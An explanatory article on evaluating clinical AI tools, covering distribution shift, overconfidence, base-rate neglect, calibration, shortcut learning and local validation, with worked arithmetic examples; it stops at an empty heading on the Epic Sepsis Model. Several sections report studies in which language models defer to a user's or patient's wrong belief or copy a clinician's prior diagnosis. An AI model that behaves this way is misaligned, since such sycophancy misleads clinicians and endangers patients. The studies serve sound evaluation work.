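# Testing clinical AI tools for distribution shift, overconfidence and base-rate neglect

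## What a clinical AI tool reports, and three ways it can mislead

A clinical AI tool is software that estimates a patient's risk, reads an image or suggests a diagnosis using a learned model, which is one fitted to a large number of past cases rather than built from hand-written rules. Hospitals use such tools to predict which inpatients will deteriorate and to flag suspicious mammograms, and doctors now put clinical questions to some of them in plain language. Testing a tool means finding out how often its output is right, for which patients, and what a clinician may conclude from it. The output can mislead in three ways: the patients may differ from those the model was fitted to (distribution shift), the tool may report more certainty than its results justify (overconfidence), and whoever reads the output may forget how common the disease is (base-rate neglect).

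### Three kinds of tool

Risk scores computed from patient records have been around for decades. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US non-federal acute care hospitals had some form of these tools built into their electronic records in 2024. Of the hospitals with such tools, 80% had at least some from the company that supplied the record system, and those models were probably trained on data from other hospitals' patients. The output is often a probability. For example, the ADNEX model estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a running example. A decision threshold turns the probability into advice. The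 usual threshold for ADNEX is 10%, and at or above it the advice is to have the more extensive operation.

Image readers analyse medical images such as mammograms, CT scans and retinal photographs. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from the last three years, though they caution that authorisation is not adoption. The outputs of image readers vary widely. Insight MMG, a mammogram reader, scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and uses the highest score for the whole examination. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a cutoff of 40 to flag examinations, which was meant to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist.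 *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, by a different team, used the same product but a separate cutoff for each way of using it, so the same score could lead to a flag in one setting but not in another.

A score can also look like a probability when it is a rank. Transpara, another mammogram reader, gives each examination a whole number from 1 to 10. According to *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, the manufacturer set the scale so that about a tenth of normal examinations get each number. Suppose 6 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer and all 6 score 10. About 99 of the 994 healthy women would also score 10, so a woman with the top score would have roughly a 6% chance of cancer.

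Language models, which learn from text and answer in words, give the least structured output. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) asked one for the three most likely diagnoses and got a ranked list without probabilities. Ruprecht (2026) reports in *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* that doctors also use these models to look up research and draft notes, and that some upload patient records to chatbots their hospital has not approved.

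US law also distinguishes between images and words. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that analyses a medical image is a medical device, which the agency oversees. Software that takes symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values and suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor can be exempt from the device requirements if, among other conditions, the doctor can review the basis for the suggestions. There may be no regulator's file on such a tool, and the hospital's own test may be the only independent one.

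The form of a tool's output limits what an evaluator can test. They can compare predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurred, but can check a ranking only for its order and a label only for whether it is right. An opinion in words must first be converted into one of these forms, for example by treating the first diagnosis it names as a label and marking it right or wrong.

### One thousand patients

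Most of the vocabulary comes from a single table. Suppose a hospital runs a tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the tool flags (90 of 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of well patients it does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the whole group who have the disease (100 of 1,000, or 10%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease (90 of 180, or 50%).

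In a group of 100 ill people and 900 well people, a tool that is right about 90% of the ill and 90% of the well is right in only half of its alarms, because it flags 90 people from each group. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table, which requires knowing who is ill. A doctor with a flagged patient doesn't know that yet, only that the patient is somewhere in the top row. The share of people in that row who are ill depends on how many ill people were in the group to begin with.

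*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) makes the same point with an algorithm of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity on two sets of patients, one with a prevalence of 50% and one with 90%. The positive predictive value works out at about 82% in the first and 98% in the second, with no change in the algorithm. (Bayes' rule is the general formula for this calculation.)

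Whether 50% is good enough depends on what an alarm leads to. ADNEX's 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour, because missing a cancer is considered far worse. By that standard, one false alarm per true alarm is easily acceptable. If the alarm led straight to a toxic drug, the same rate might be intolerable. In the bottom row of the table, 10 of the 820 unflagged patients (about 1.2%) are ill, and the lack of an alarm might falsely reassure them.

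### Ranking patients and stating their risk

In the table, the tool has only two outputs, flag and no flag. A tool that gives a score or a probability needs two further checks, and it can do well on one while failing the other.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank ill patients above well ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the share of all possible pairs of one ill and one well patient in which the ill patient has the higher score, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

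Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated tool gives a 20% probability of disease, about 20% have the disease.

Suppose a tool assesses ten patients, two of them ill. It gives the two ill patients risks of 95% and 90%, and each of the eight well patients a risk of 60%. In all 16 pairs of an ill and a well patient, the ill patient scores higher, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the probabilities are badly wrong. They add up to 6.65 expected cases when there are 2, and none of the eight patients with a stated risk of 60% is ill. A doctor who treats at a risk of 50% or more would treat all ten. If every probability is divided by 100, the order doesn't change and the AUROC is still 1, but the highest risk is now under 1% and the same doctor would treat no one. Van Calster and colleagues apply this division to ADNEX,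 where it would steer even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer away from the extensive operation.

Real tools show milder versions of this problem. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models of heart-disease risk that other researchers had compared on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. But the one with the slightly higher AUROC overstated risk, so a hospital choosing by AUROC alone would have picked the worse tool. At the traditional 20% threshold for intervention, that model would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the other.

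Conversely, a tool that gave all 1,000 patients in the table a 10% risk would be well calibrated, since 10% of them are ill, but useless for deciding whom to examine first.

### The three problems

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients, data or disease definitions a tool learned from and those it now encounters. It can arise when the tool is moved to a new place or as time passes in the old one. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes three forms. The mix of patients can change, as when a model trained on elderly people is used on younger ones. The disease can become more or less common, as in an outbreak. The link between findings and diagnosis can also change, as when a new guideline attaches a different label to the same patient. Changes in record-keeping alone can cause a shift. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance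 in medical artificial intelligence* lists coding conventions and documentation habits among the causes for record-based tools. The screen may show no sign of a shift, because the tool keeps producing numbers in the same format.

A tool is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the rate at which its answers are right. If it attaches 90% confidence to each of 100 diagnoses and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. One common source is overfitting, in which a model that is too flexible for the amount of data learns chance features of its training cases as if they were real patterns. Its probabilities for new patients then tend to be too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. A tool that states a 1% risk when the true risk is 5% is also overconfident, in this case that the patient is well. Guan and colleagues warn that one extreme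 laboratory value or unreadable image can also produce a confident wrong prediction in a single case. A language model may express its confidence only through wording, such as "this is" rather than "this could be", which makes that confidence harder to measure.

Base-rate neglect is judging how likely a disease is from the test result alone, ignoring how common the disease is. In the table, it would mean concluding that a flagged patient has a 90% chance of disease, when the chance is 50%. The mistake is to confuse the share of ill patients who are flagged with the share of flagged patients who are ill, which can differ greatly when a disease is rare. If a tool outputs only a label, the person reading it is the one who makes this mistake, but a language model that interprets a test result for a doctor can make the same mistake.

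### How they compound

Anna, an invented patient, is 45 and sees her general practitioner about a swollen calf. Her practice has just adopted a hospital clinic's tool, which uses patients' records to flag those who may have a blood clot in the leg. The hospital's figures matched those in the table: 10% of patients had a clot, the tool's sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, and half of the flagged patients had a clot. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the tool prints "50%" beside every alarm, which was the correct figure in the hospital.

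At the practice, only 1% of such patients have a clot. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have a clot, and the tool flags 9 of them. It also flags a tenth of the 990 who don't, which is 99 people. Anna is one of the 108 flagged patients, 9 of whom have a clot, so her chance of having one is about 8%.

The screen still shows 50% because nobody has adjusted the tool to its new patients. That figure was right in the hospital but is now six times too high. Her doctor could catch the error, because he knows from experience that he sees a clot in perhaps one such leg in a hundred, but he ignores this and sends her for an urgent scan. He will do the same for the other 107 patients with alarms, and 99 of the 108 scans will find nothing. If the screen had shown only a red flag, a doctor who remembered "90% sensitive, 90% specific" from the brochure might have made a larger error and put her chance of a clot at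 90%.

This example is lenient because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same after the move to general practice. Both could fall, because people often see a general practitioner earlier in an illness, with fainter signs and with other complaints that resemble it. If specificity fell to 80%, the tool would flag 198 well patients alongside the 9 ill ones, and Anna's chance of being ill would be about 4%.

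Checking the AUROC at the practice could miss the problem. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced this kind of shift in 30 medical image tasks by resampling the test images so that some classes became up to ten times as common as others. As the gap widened, the stated probabilities became less accurate, and cutoffs tuned on the original data were no longer the best. The AUROC stayed reliable throughout, so it did not reveal either problem.

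A shift can also make a model understate risk. In an example from Guan and colleagues, this may happen when a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis is used in one where 20% do, and doctors then miss patients who have it. Every probability a tool prints has some base rate built into it, so it isn't safe for a doctor to mark down every alarm without knowing which base rate was used. If someone has already adjusted the tool to the practice, so that it prints 8% for Anna, a doctor who discounts that figure because clots are rare counts the rarity twice.

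### The order of the questions

In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 82% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. "Accuracy" could mean several of the things above, and an evaluator does best to check them in a particular order.

The evaluator first needs to establish what the output means, because there is no point in checking the calibration of a 1-to-10 rank. The next step is to establish who the patients are, how they differ from those the tool learned from, and how many have the disease. The evaluator then needs the tool's results on this group, since figures from elsewhere may not apply. Ranking should be checked before probabilities, because recalibration can often repair probabilities that are too high or too low but does little for a tool that cannot tell ill patients from well ones in this group. Once a cutoff is chosen,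 sensitivity, specificity and the local base rate together give the positive predictive value, which is the figure a doctor needs when responding to an alarm.

Average performance over a thousand ordinary patients is a poor guide to performance on a rare or strange case, so the evaluator has to check separately whether the tool's confidence falls when the case is unfamiliar. The last thing to evaluate is how the clinician uses the tool. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration do not show that a model should guide decisions, because neither accounts for the harm done by a false alarm or a missed case. Those harms depend on what the doctor does after seeing the output, which in Anna's case was to order a scan.

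## How machine errors differ from clinicians' errors

Anna's doctor and the tool on his screen both got her case wrong, but in different ways. The tool would have shown the hospital's figure beside every alarm until somebody changed it, but on a quieter morning her doctor might have remembered how rare clots are in his practice. An evaluator can therefore detect errors that vary with a clinician's state by looking at when they happen, and errors built into a model by looking at which patients they affect.

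### Fatigue and burnout

The best-known figures on exhausted doctors come from a survey of 6,695 US physicians that Tawfik and colleagues published in 2018. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* reports that 77.6% of the doctors who reported a major error in the previous three months had burnout, compared with 51.5% of the rest. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of reporting an error (the chance of reporting one divided by the chance of not reporting one) were 2.22 times as high with burnout. The link with fatigue was weaker, with excessively fatigued doctors almost 40% more likely to report an error, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Burnout and Medical Errors* (2018). Only 19% of those who opened the invitation completed the survey, and both errors and burnout were self-reported. Making a serious mistake can also cause burnout, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

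Studies of errors by hour of shift give more direct evidence about the cause. *Effect of Shift Schedule and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* covers 2,922,377 examinations at a practice whose radiologists read images remotely. In 4,294 of them (0.15%), a later review found a major discrepancy with the first reading. These errors occurred on average 9 hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. Shifts with an error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

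The second finding doesn't show that radiologists make more errors per examination on busy shifts, because a busy shift offers more chances to err. If the error rate per examination were constant, a shift's chance of containing an error would be roughly proportional to its number of examinations. The average size of the shifts with errors would then be the mean plus the variance divided by the mean. With a mean of 67.6 and a standard deviation of 60.2, this comes to 67.6 + 60.2²/67.6, or about 121 examinations, which is almost exactly what the study found. The count by hour also depends on how many images radiologists read in each hour.

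An error rate per image avoids this problem. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study in which Ruutiainen and colleagues checked 8,062 images read by ten trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. The rate of major discrepancies was 2% in the last two hours and 1% earlier. The effect of night work seems to depend on the task. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* quotes figures in which the error rate for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight, but the rate for plain X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT rose only from 0.13% to 0.14%. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts, but it had only 99 missed or overcalled findings in 1,006 X-rays, so it could have missed a modest difference.

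The largest effects come from very long shifts. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* uses 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 first-year US doctors and compares each doctor's months with one another. The odds of reporting a significant fatigue-related error were 3.5 times as high in months with one to four shifts of 24 hours or more as in months with none, and 7.5 times as high in months with five or more. These errors were also self-reported, but *Doctors' Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* describes a randomised US trial in which junior doctors made serious medication errors substantially more often on shifts of over 24 hours than on shifts of under 16.

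It's less clear that an ordinary working day does much harm. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses who rate the urgency of calls to a Swedish medical advice line, and they published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Nurses gave the highest urgency to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight, which could reflect fatigue, but the people who ring at midnight may also be sicker. The researchers therefore compared nurses finishing a morning shift with nurses starting an afternoon one, during the overlap when calls went to either group more or less at random. Across 9,648 calls, the two groups' ratings differed by only 0.05 standard deviations. Comparing calls before and after a break showed no sign of fatigue either. The researchers measured changes in ratings,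 which could stay the same while mistakes increased, and their findings don't apply to a 24-hour shift. Anyone who compares a hospital's errors by time of day first needs to check that the patients are comparable.

Evidence on whether rest reduces clinicians' errors is also mixed. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital that limits radiologists to 12 consecutive hours and gives them 24 hours off before a night shift and 48 after it. Supervisors there corrected night reports no more often than day reports, though the night staff had fewer reports to write per hour (20 compared with 26). But *Residents' perspective on duty hours at an Israeli tertiary hospital* cites an intensive care study in which critical errors rose after a switch to shorter shifts. Shorter shifts can mean more handovers or more patients per doctor, and either might cancel the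 benefit of sleep.

### First impressions, recent cases and senior colleagues

Rested clinicians also make mistakes, for example by anchoring, which means giving too much weight to one piece of information, often the first, and adjusting too little for what comes later. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for anchoring in 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals. The patients all had heart failure and were short of breath, which could mean that their heart failure had worsened or that they had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). In 4.1% of visits, the note a nurse wrote before the doctor arrived mentioned heart failure.

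After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors tested for a clot in 8.8% of visits with such a note and 13.4% of visits without one. Among patients who were tested, those with a note were tested 15.5 minutes later. The note did not signal a lower risk, since about the same share of both groups had a clot diagnosed within 30 days (1.2% with a note and 1.1% without). In the emergency department, however, doctors diagnosed clots in only 0.08% of patients with a note, compared with 0.23% of those without. The note apparently delayed the diagnosis, but notes were not assigned at random, and a patient who told the nurse "it's my heart again" may have told the doctor the same thing.

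Recent cases can also distort judgement. In an earlier study of the same hospitals, which Ly and colleagues cite, doctors who had recently had a patient with a pulmonary embolism tested later patients for it more often. One case is very weak evidence of how common clots are among the next hundred patients, so this is also a base-rate error.

Hierarchy can stop a junior clinician from correcting an error they have noticed. In the simulation behind *Facing hierarchy*, eight trainee obstetricians watched their supervising physician make a wrong decision that endangered a mother and her baby. In some responses, they only reported clinical facts, while in others they arranged the facts to sway the supervisor. The simulation can show how juniors hedge a challenge, but eight people are too few to show how often juniors stay silent. Interviews in *Understanding determinants of infection control practices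 in surgery* suggest two reasons for staying silent. Surgical trainees assumed that the consultant knew more, and other operating-theatre staff were afraid of offending the surgeon.

Simulations may understate how readily trainees defer to senior clinicians. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the actors who played physicians came across as dismissive rather than authoritative, and the facilitators wondered whether this made it easier for students to object. Trainees find it harder to contradict a real consultant who also writes their reference.

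### The same mistake on every similar patient

Unlike a clinician, a fixed model isn't affected by fatigue or memories of recent patients. Given the same input, a risk score or image reader will normally produce the same output. Its mistakes are therefore concentrated in particular kinds of patient, and they recur until someone changes the model.

Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer. A radiologist misses 100 of them through lapses that could have happened with any patient. A tool also misses 100, but all of them have the same unusual type of tumour. Both have a sensitivity of 90%. If a second radiologist of the same standard reads every scan and errs independently, she will catch 90 of the first radiologist's 100 misses, whereas a second copy of the tool will catch none of the first copy's. Patients with the unusual tumour who seek another opinion at another hospital will get the same wrong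 answer if that hospital bought the same product. This is quite likely, because many hospitals get their models from the company that supplies their record system.

Radiologists' errors are not fully independent of one another, because some tumours are hard for everybody to see. An evaluator therefore has to measure how far radiologists' misses overlap with the tool's. The tool repeats its errors, so an evaluator who discovers that it misses an unusual tumour type can reproduce the failure at will, and the manufacturer can correct it everywhere at once. If a radiologist missed a tumour because she was tired, showing her the same scan the next morning may not reproduce the error.

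### Why the score can stay high on an unfamiliar case

Many image-reading tools, and some others, are classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. If a patient's disease isn't on the list, the classifier still assigns one of the listed labels, and the percentage beside it can be high because of how it is calculated.

A typical classifier first computes a raw score for each label. It then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, in which e is about 2.718:

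probability of a label = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a chest X-ray model has three possible labels and gives a typical case of pneumonia the scores 6 for pneumonia, 2 for heart failure and 1 for normal. The exponentials of these scores are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 413.5. The model's probability of pneumonia is 403.4 ÷ 413.5, or 97.6%.

The next patient has a rare lung disease that was not in the tool's training data. No label matches well, and the scores are −4, −8 and −9, each 10 lower than before. The probability of pneumonia is still 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Lowering every score by 10 multiplies all three exponentials by the same tiny number, which cancels in the division. The probability reflects how well pneumonia fits compared with the other labels on the list, but it is easily misread as showing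 that pneumonia fits well. The raw scores may give some warning, but an imperfect one, because training with softmax rewards the right differences between scores and does not constrain their overall level.

Extreme inputs can raise a model's confidence. In a simple model where each score grows in proportion to the findings, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top label a probability of 66.5%. Doubling the findings doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0 and raises that probability to 86.7%, and tripling them raises it to 95.0%. A laboratory value typed in the wrong units could have this effect, so a patient unlike anyone in the training data would get a more confident prediction than an ordinary patient.

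A tool with a fixed list of labels divides 100% probability among them, so with three labels the highest probability can never fall below 33.3%, even if none of them fits the patient. A tool that looks for a single disease has two labels, yes and no, and a patient with some other serious illness may get a confident "no". Developers can add an "other" label, but the tool learns it from the unusual cases they collected, and the next unusual case may look different.

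A clinician who thinks an X-ray looks strange can call a colleague instead of choosing a diagnosis from a list. This advantage is probably greatest when the case looks odd and smallest when a rare disease resembles a common one. For example, the emergency doctors in the study of heart failure ordered fewer tests when they had a familiar explanation.

### Where language models blur the contrast

Language models can answer "I don't know", and their answers change with circumstances in ways that a fixed classifier's output usually doesn't. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) lists several such failures from earlier studies: models gave inconsistent answers when run repeatedly on identical input, their accuracy shifted when the same clinical facts came in a different order, and they endorsed unsafe premises they should have corrected.

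A language model's answers can vary between runs because the model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks among those words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Average accuracy can hide this variation. If 100 answers change from right to wrong in a second run and another 100 change from wrong to right, the total score stays the same, so an evaluator has to compare the runs case by case.

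Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested whether the way a case is presented changes a model's advice. They wrote ten short cases, each in two versions with the same clinical facts, and had GPT-4 answer as 500 imaginary clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, sex and place of work (Petrova, 2025, describes the design in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*). In one case, every response included pulmonary embolism among the possible diagnoses when the description began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% did when it began with the patient's chronic lung disease.

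GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of responses when the case gave survival figures and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 in earlier research on physicians. GPT-4 also rated a treatment inappropriate in 85% of responses when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. It showed a marked bias in nine of the ten cases, all except the one about base rates.

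The comparison with doctors is rough, because the human figures came from other studies with similar cases. The 500 personas are also not equivalent to 500 clinicians, since their characteristics made no significant difference to the biases. This suggests that the researchers essentially asked one respondent 500 times, which may be why some of the results are so extreme. Doctors differ in how much a phrase sways them, but everyone who uses the same model is exposed to the same bias.

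Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, tested six models on 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing examination, adding one sentence in favour of a wrong answer to each question. Telling the model that most of its colleagues believed the wrong answer lowered performance most, by 24.9% on average. Performance fell by 18.2% with a sentence about how doctors most frequently diagnose such cases, by 12.9% with one about a recent similar patient, and by 8.1% with one stating that the model itself was initially confident of the wrong answer.

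This looks like a junior doctor deferring to the team, though part of the drop may come from trusting false testimony rather than from flawed reasoning. What most colleagues think, or what doctors usually diagnose, would be real evidence if it were true, and a sensible doctor would give it some weight. The sentence about the model's own initial confidence adds no fact about the patient, and it had the smallest effect. The result for the patient is the same either way, because a colleague who confidently states a wrong diagnosis can sway the tool towards it.

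Patients can do this too. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned the same number of examination questions into conversations in which another language model played the patient. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient had settled on a wrong answer and emphasized the facts that supported it, but still reported the facts against it. After three rounds, the tested model had to choose one of four answers.

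Accuracy fell in all six main models, from 82.3% to 73.8% in GPT-4o and from 64.0% to 25.0% in GPT-3.5. In GPT-3.5, 81% of the errors matched the patient's belief, so about 61% of all its answers did. Zuo and colleagues compare such figures with the one third expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. This somewhat exaggerates the effect, because they gave the patient the most plausible wrong option, which would probably attract more than a third of the errors anyway. The fall in accuracy doesn't depend on the assumption that errors spread evenly.

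The score of a seventh model, o1-mini, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, barely changed (87.2% to 85.1%). All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so an evaluator can use these results to decide what to test in a current product, but not to predict its score. The forced choice also made the test harsher than clinical practice, because the models could not say that the patient's theory seemed doubtful and suggest an examination.

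A model's diagnoses can also depend on whether it answers before or after the clinician. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which a clinician and a model each gave diagnoses. When the model answered second, it reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. To measure what the model adds, an evaluator should run it before showing it anyone's opinion.

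### A shared name and a shared cause

Language models may have picked up human biases partly from human writing. Amoei and colleagues note that a model trained largely on medical text could absorb the habits of thought that mislead doctors. But the second model Wang and Redelmeier tested, Gemini 1.0 Pro, doesn't fit the simple version of this explanation. Petrova reports that it showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case, and that some of its other biases ran in the opposite direction to the human ones. For example, it became less likely to order a test when a case put pressure on the clinician to order it. If both models had simply inherited human biases from similar text, their errors should have been more alike.

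Even among humans, one name for an error can cover two mechanisms. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* uses "anchoring" only for the weight a person gives an early cue, not for changes in how they search for evidence. By that definition, the emergency doctors who ordered fewer tests for clots may have both anchored and changed how they searched.

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy has to address the cause of an error. A trainee who keeps quiet for fear of the surgeon might speak up in a kinder department. A language model's agreement more likely comes from training that rewards answers people like, so changing the hospital's culture won't reduce it. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the problem either. In the tests with opinionated patients, it made the answers more predictable but no more accurate, and the accuracy of one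 small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fell by a further 13.3 points. Errors that had varied from run to run may have become consistent.

Instructions to think harder have a poor record with both clinicians and models. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people stop and consider alternatives, failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Zuo and colleagues tried three written instructions on six models. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects recovered 2.5 to 5.5 points of accuracy, but telling them to separate facts from the patient's opinions before deciding made four of the six worse. Schmidgall and colleagues had more success with GPT-4. A short warning raised its accuracy on questions with a false claim about frequency from 62.7% to 72.0%, close to its normal 72.7%. Most of the other models improved much less.

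A second reader helps less when the first has already shaped what the second one sees. When o1-mini questioned the opinionated patients, it was right 85.1% of the time. When it read the transcript of another model's consultation, it was right 63.7% to 75.5% of the time, depending on which model had asked the questions. It did much better than the weaker models had on their own consultations, but no better than GPT-4o had on its own. The same caution applies to a consultant who reviews a case from a junior's summary.

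Rest, a second reader and a checklist each suit some of these causes and not others.

| Cause | Who is affected | How errors cluster | What reveals them | Which safeguard is likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Clinicians | In time, late in long shifts | Errors per case by hour of shift, among comparable patients | Rest, if handovers and workload don't cancel the gain; a rested second reader |
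| Anchoring on early information | Clinicians and language models | By case type, where a diagnosis or striking symptom comes first | The same facts in another order, or without the early label | A second reader who starts from the symptoms; rest probably does little, and checklists have weak support |
| A recent memorable case | Clinicians; language models if the prompt mentions one | In time, after that case | Rates of testing before and after it | A second reader who didn't see that patient; a checklist that states the base rate may help |
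| Deference to a senior or a user | Junior staff and language models | By who speaks first | Answers given before and after the other person's opinion | A second reader who answers first; a checklist may help staff to speak up, while warnings to models give uneven results |
| A missing label | Classifiers | By case type, in diseases outside the list | Cases of diseases the tool was never taught | A clinician as second reader, with a checklist item asking whether any label fits; a second copy of the tool is useless |
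| A flaw in a fixed model | Every site that uses the model | By case type, at all hours | Error rates for each kind of patient | A second reader who errs on different cases; rest has no effect |
| Random choice of words | Language models | Scattered, mostly in cases where the model's answer is finely balanced | The same question asked several times | Several runs compared case by case, with a clinician reading those that disagree |

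## Checking the tool on the hospital's own patients, at the start and over time

A fixed model repeats its mistakes on the same kinds of patient, so a hospital that wants to adopt one needs to know how many such patients it treats. The developer's figures can't show this because they come from other hospitals. The hospital can find out through local validation, which means running the tool on its own patients, usually with the output hidden from staff, and comparing the output with what happened to the patients. Because patients, equipment and working habits keep changing, the hospital has to repeat the comparison for as long as it uses the tool.

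### Four kinds of shift

X is everything a tool reads about a patient, and Y is whether the patient has the disease. The three forms of shift that Guan and colleagues distinguish differ in which probabilities change. Hospitals also encounter a fourth form, in which only the definition of the disease changes.

When the inputs shift, P(X) changes, but P(Y | X), the chance of disease given the findings, does not. For example, if a hospital opens a trauma centre, its sepsis tool will start receiving the records of many young and previously healthy people. New equipment often changes P(Y | X) too, though it can look like a shift in the inputs alone. Suppose a laboratory buys an analyser that reads lactate (a blood marker that rises in severe illness) 0.3 mmol/L higher than the old one did. A patient whose result would have been 1.8 now gets 2.1 and crosses a cutoff of 2 without being any sicker,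 so a result of 2.1 now goes with less disease than it used to. A new scanner can cause the same problem for a tool that reads images.

In a prevalence shift, P(Y) changes, but P(X | Y), the pattern of findings in ill and in well patients, stays the same. The move from the hospital to Anna's practice was a prevalence shift. If nothing else has changed, a short formula can correct the tool's probabilities for the new prevalence.

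The link between a patient's data and the outcome, P(Y | X), can itself change. Suppose doctors order a lactate test only if they suspect sepsis, and a sepsis tool has learned to treat the order as a warning sign. The hospital then starts testing everyone who comes to the emergency department. The order now shows only that the patient came in, and correcting the score for prevalence won't repair it.

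A tool's measured performance can change when the outcome is defined differently, even if the patients and scores are identical. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at nine US hospitals. Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85, and a definition based on Medicare's quality rules gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94. If the AUROC differs between two reports, an evaluator should first check that both used the same definition.

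The mix of patients can also change the AUROC. In the same study, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 overall to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all encounters, the emergency department sent the patient home. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and the tool could probably rank them easily below the sick inpatients, which raised the overall AUROC. A hospital that plans to use the tool mainly on admitted patients should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

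### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A model can do well in testing by relying on a feature that often appears with the disease in its training data but is medically unrelated to it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. At another hospital, the feature may be absent or may be associated with something else.

The classic example is a 2018 chest X-ray study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. Zech and colleagues trained models on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A model trained on both had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from the same two places but only 0.82 on images from Indiana. A model could also identify which of the two places an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. When the researchers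 made pneumonia ten times as common in one place as in the other, results improved on images from those two places but not on images from Indiana.

A tool can achieve a good AUROC on pooled data just by detecting which hospital each X-ray came from. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 340 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, 10 of them with pneumonia. The tool gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one, using no information about the patients' lungs. There are 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 pairs of an ill and a well patient. The ill patient scores higher in 336,600 of them and ties in 234,300, so the AUROC is 0.79, counting each tie as half. Within either hospital alone, it is 0.5. An evaluator should therefore calculate the AUROC separately for each site and each scanner.

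Patient records contain similar clues, because doctors order tests and treatments for the patients they are worried about. If a model uses those orders, its predictions may only reflect what the doctor already thinks. This was a central concern in the best-documented case of a widely used tool that did badly in local tests.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

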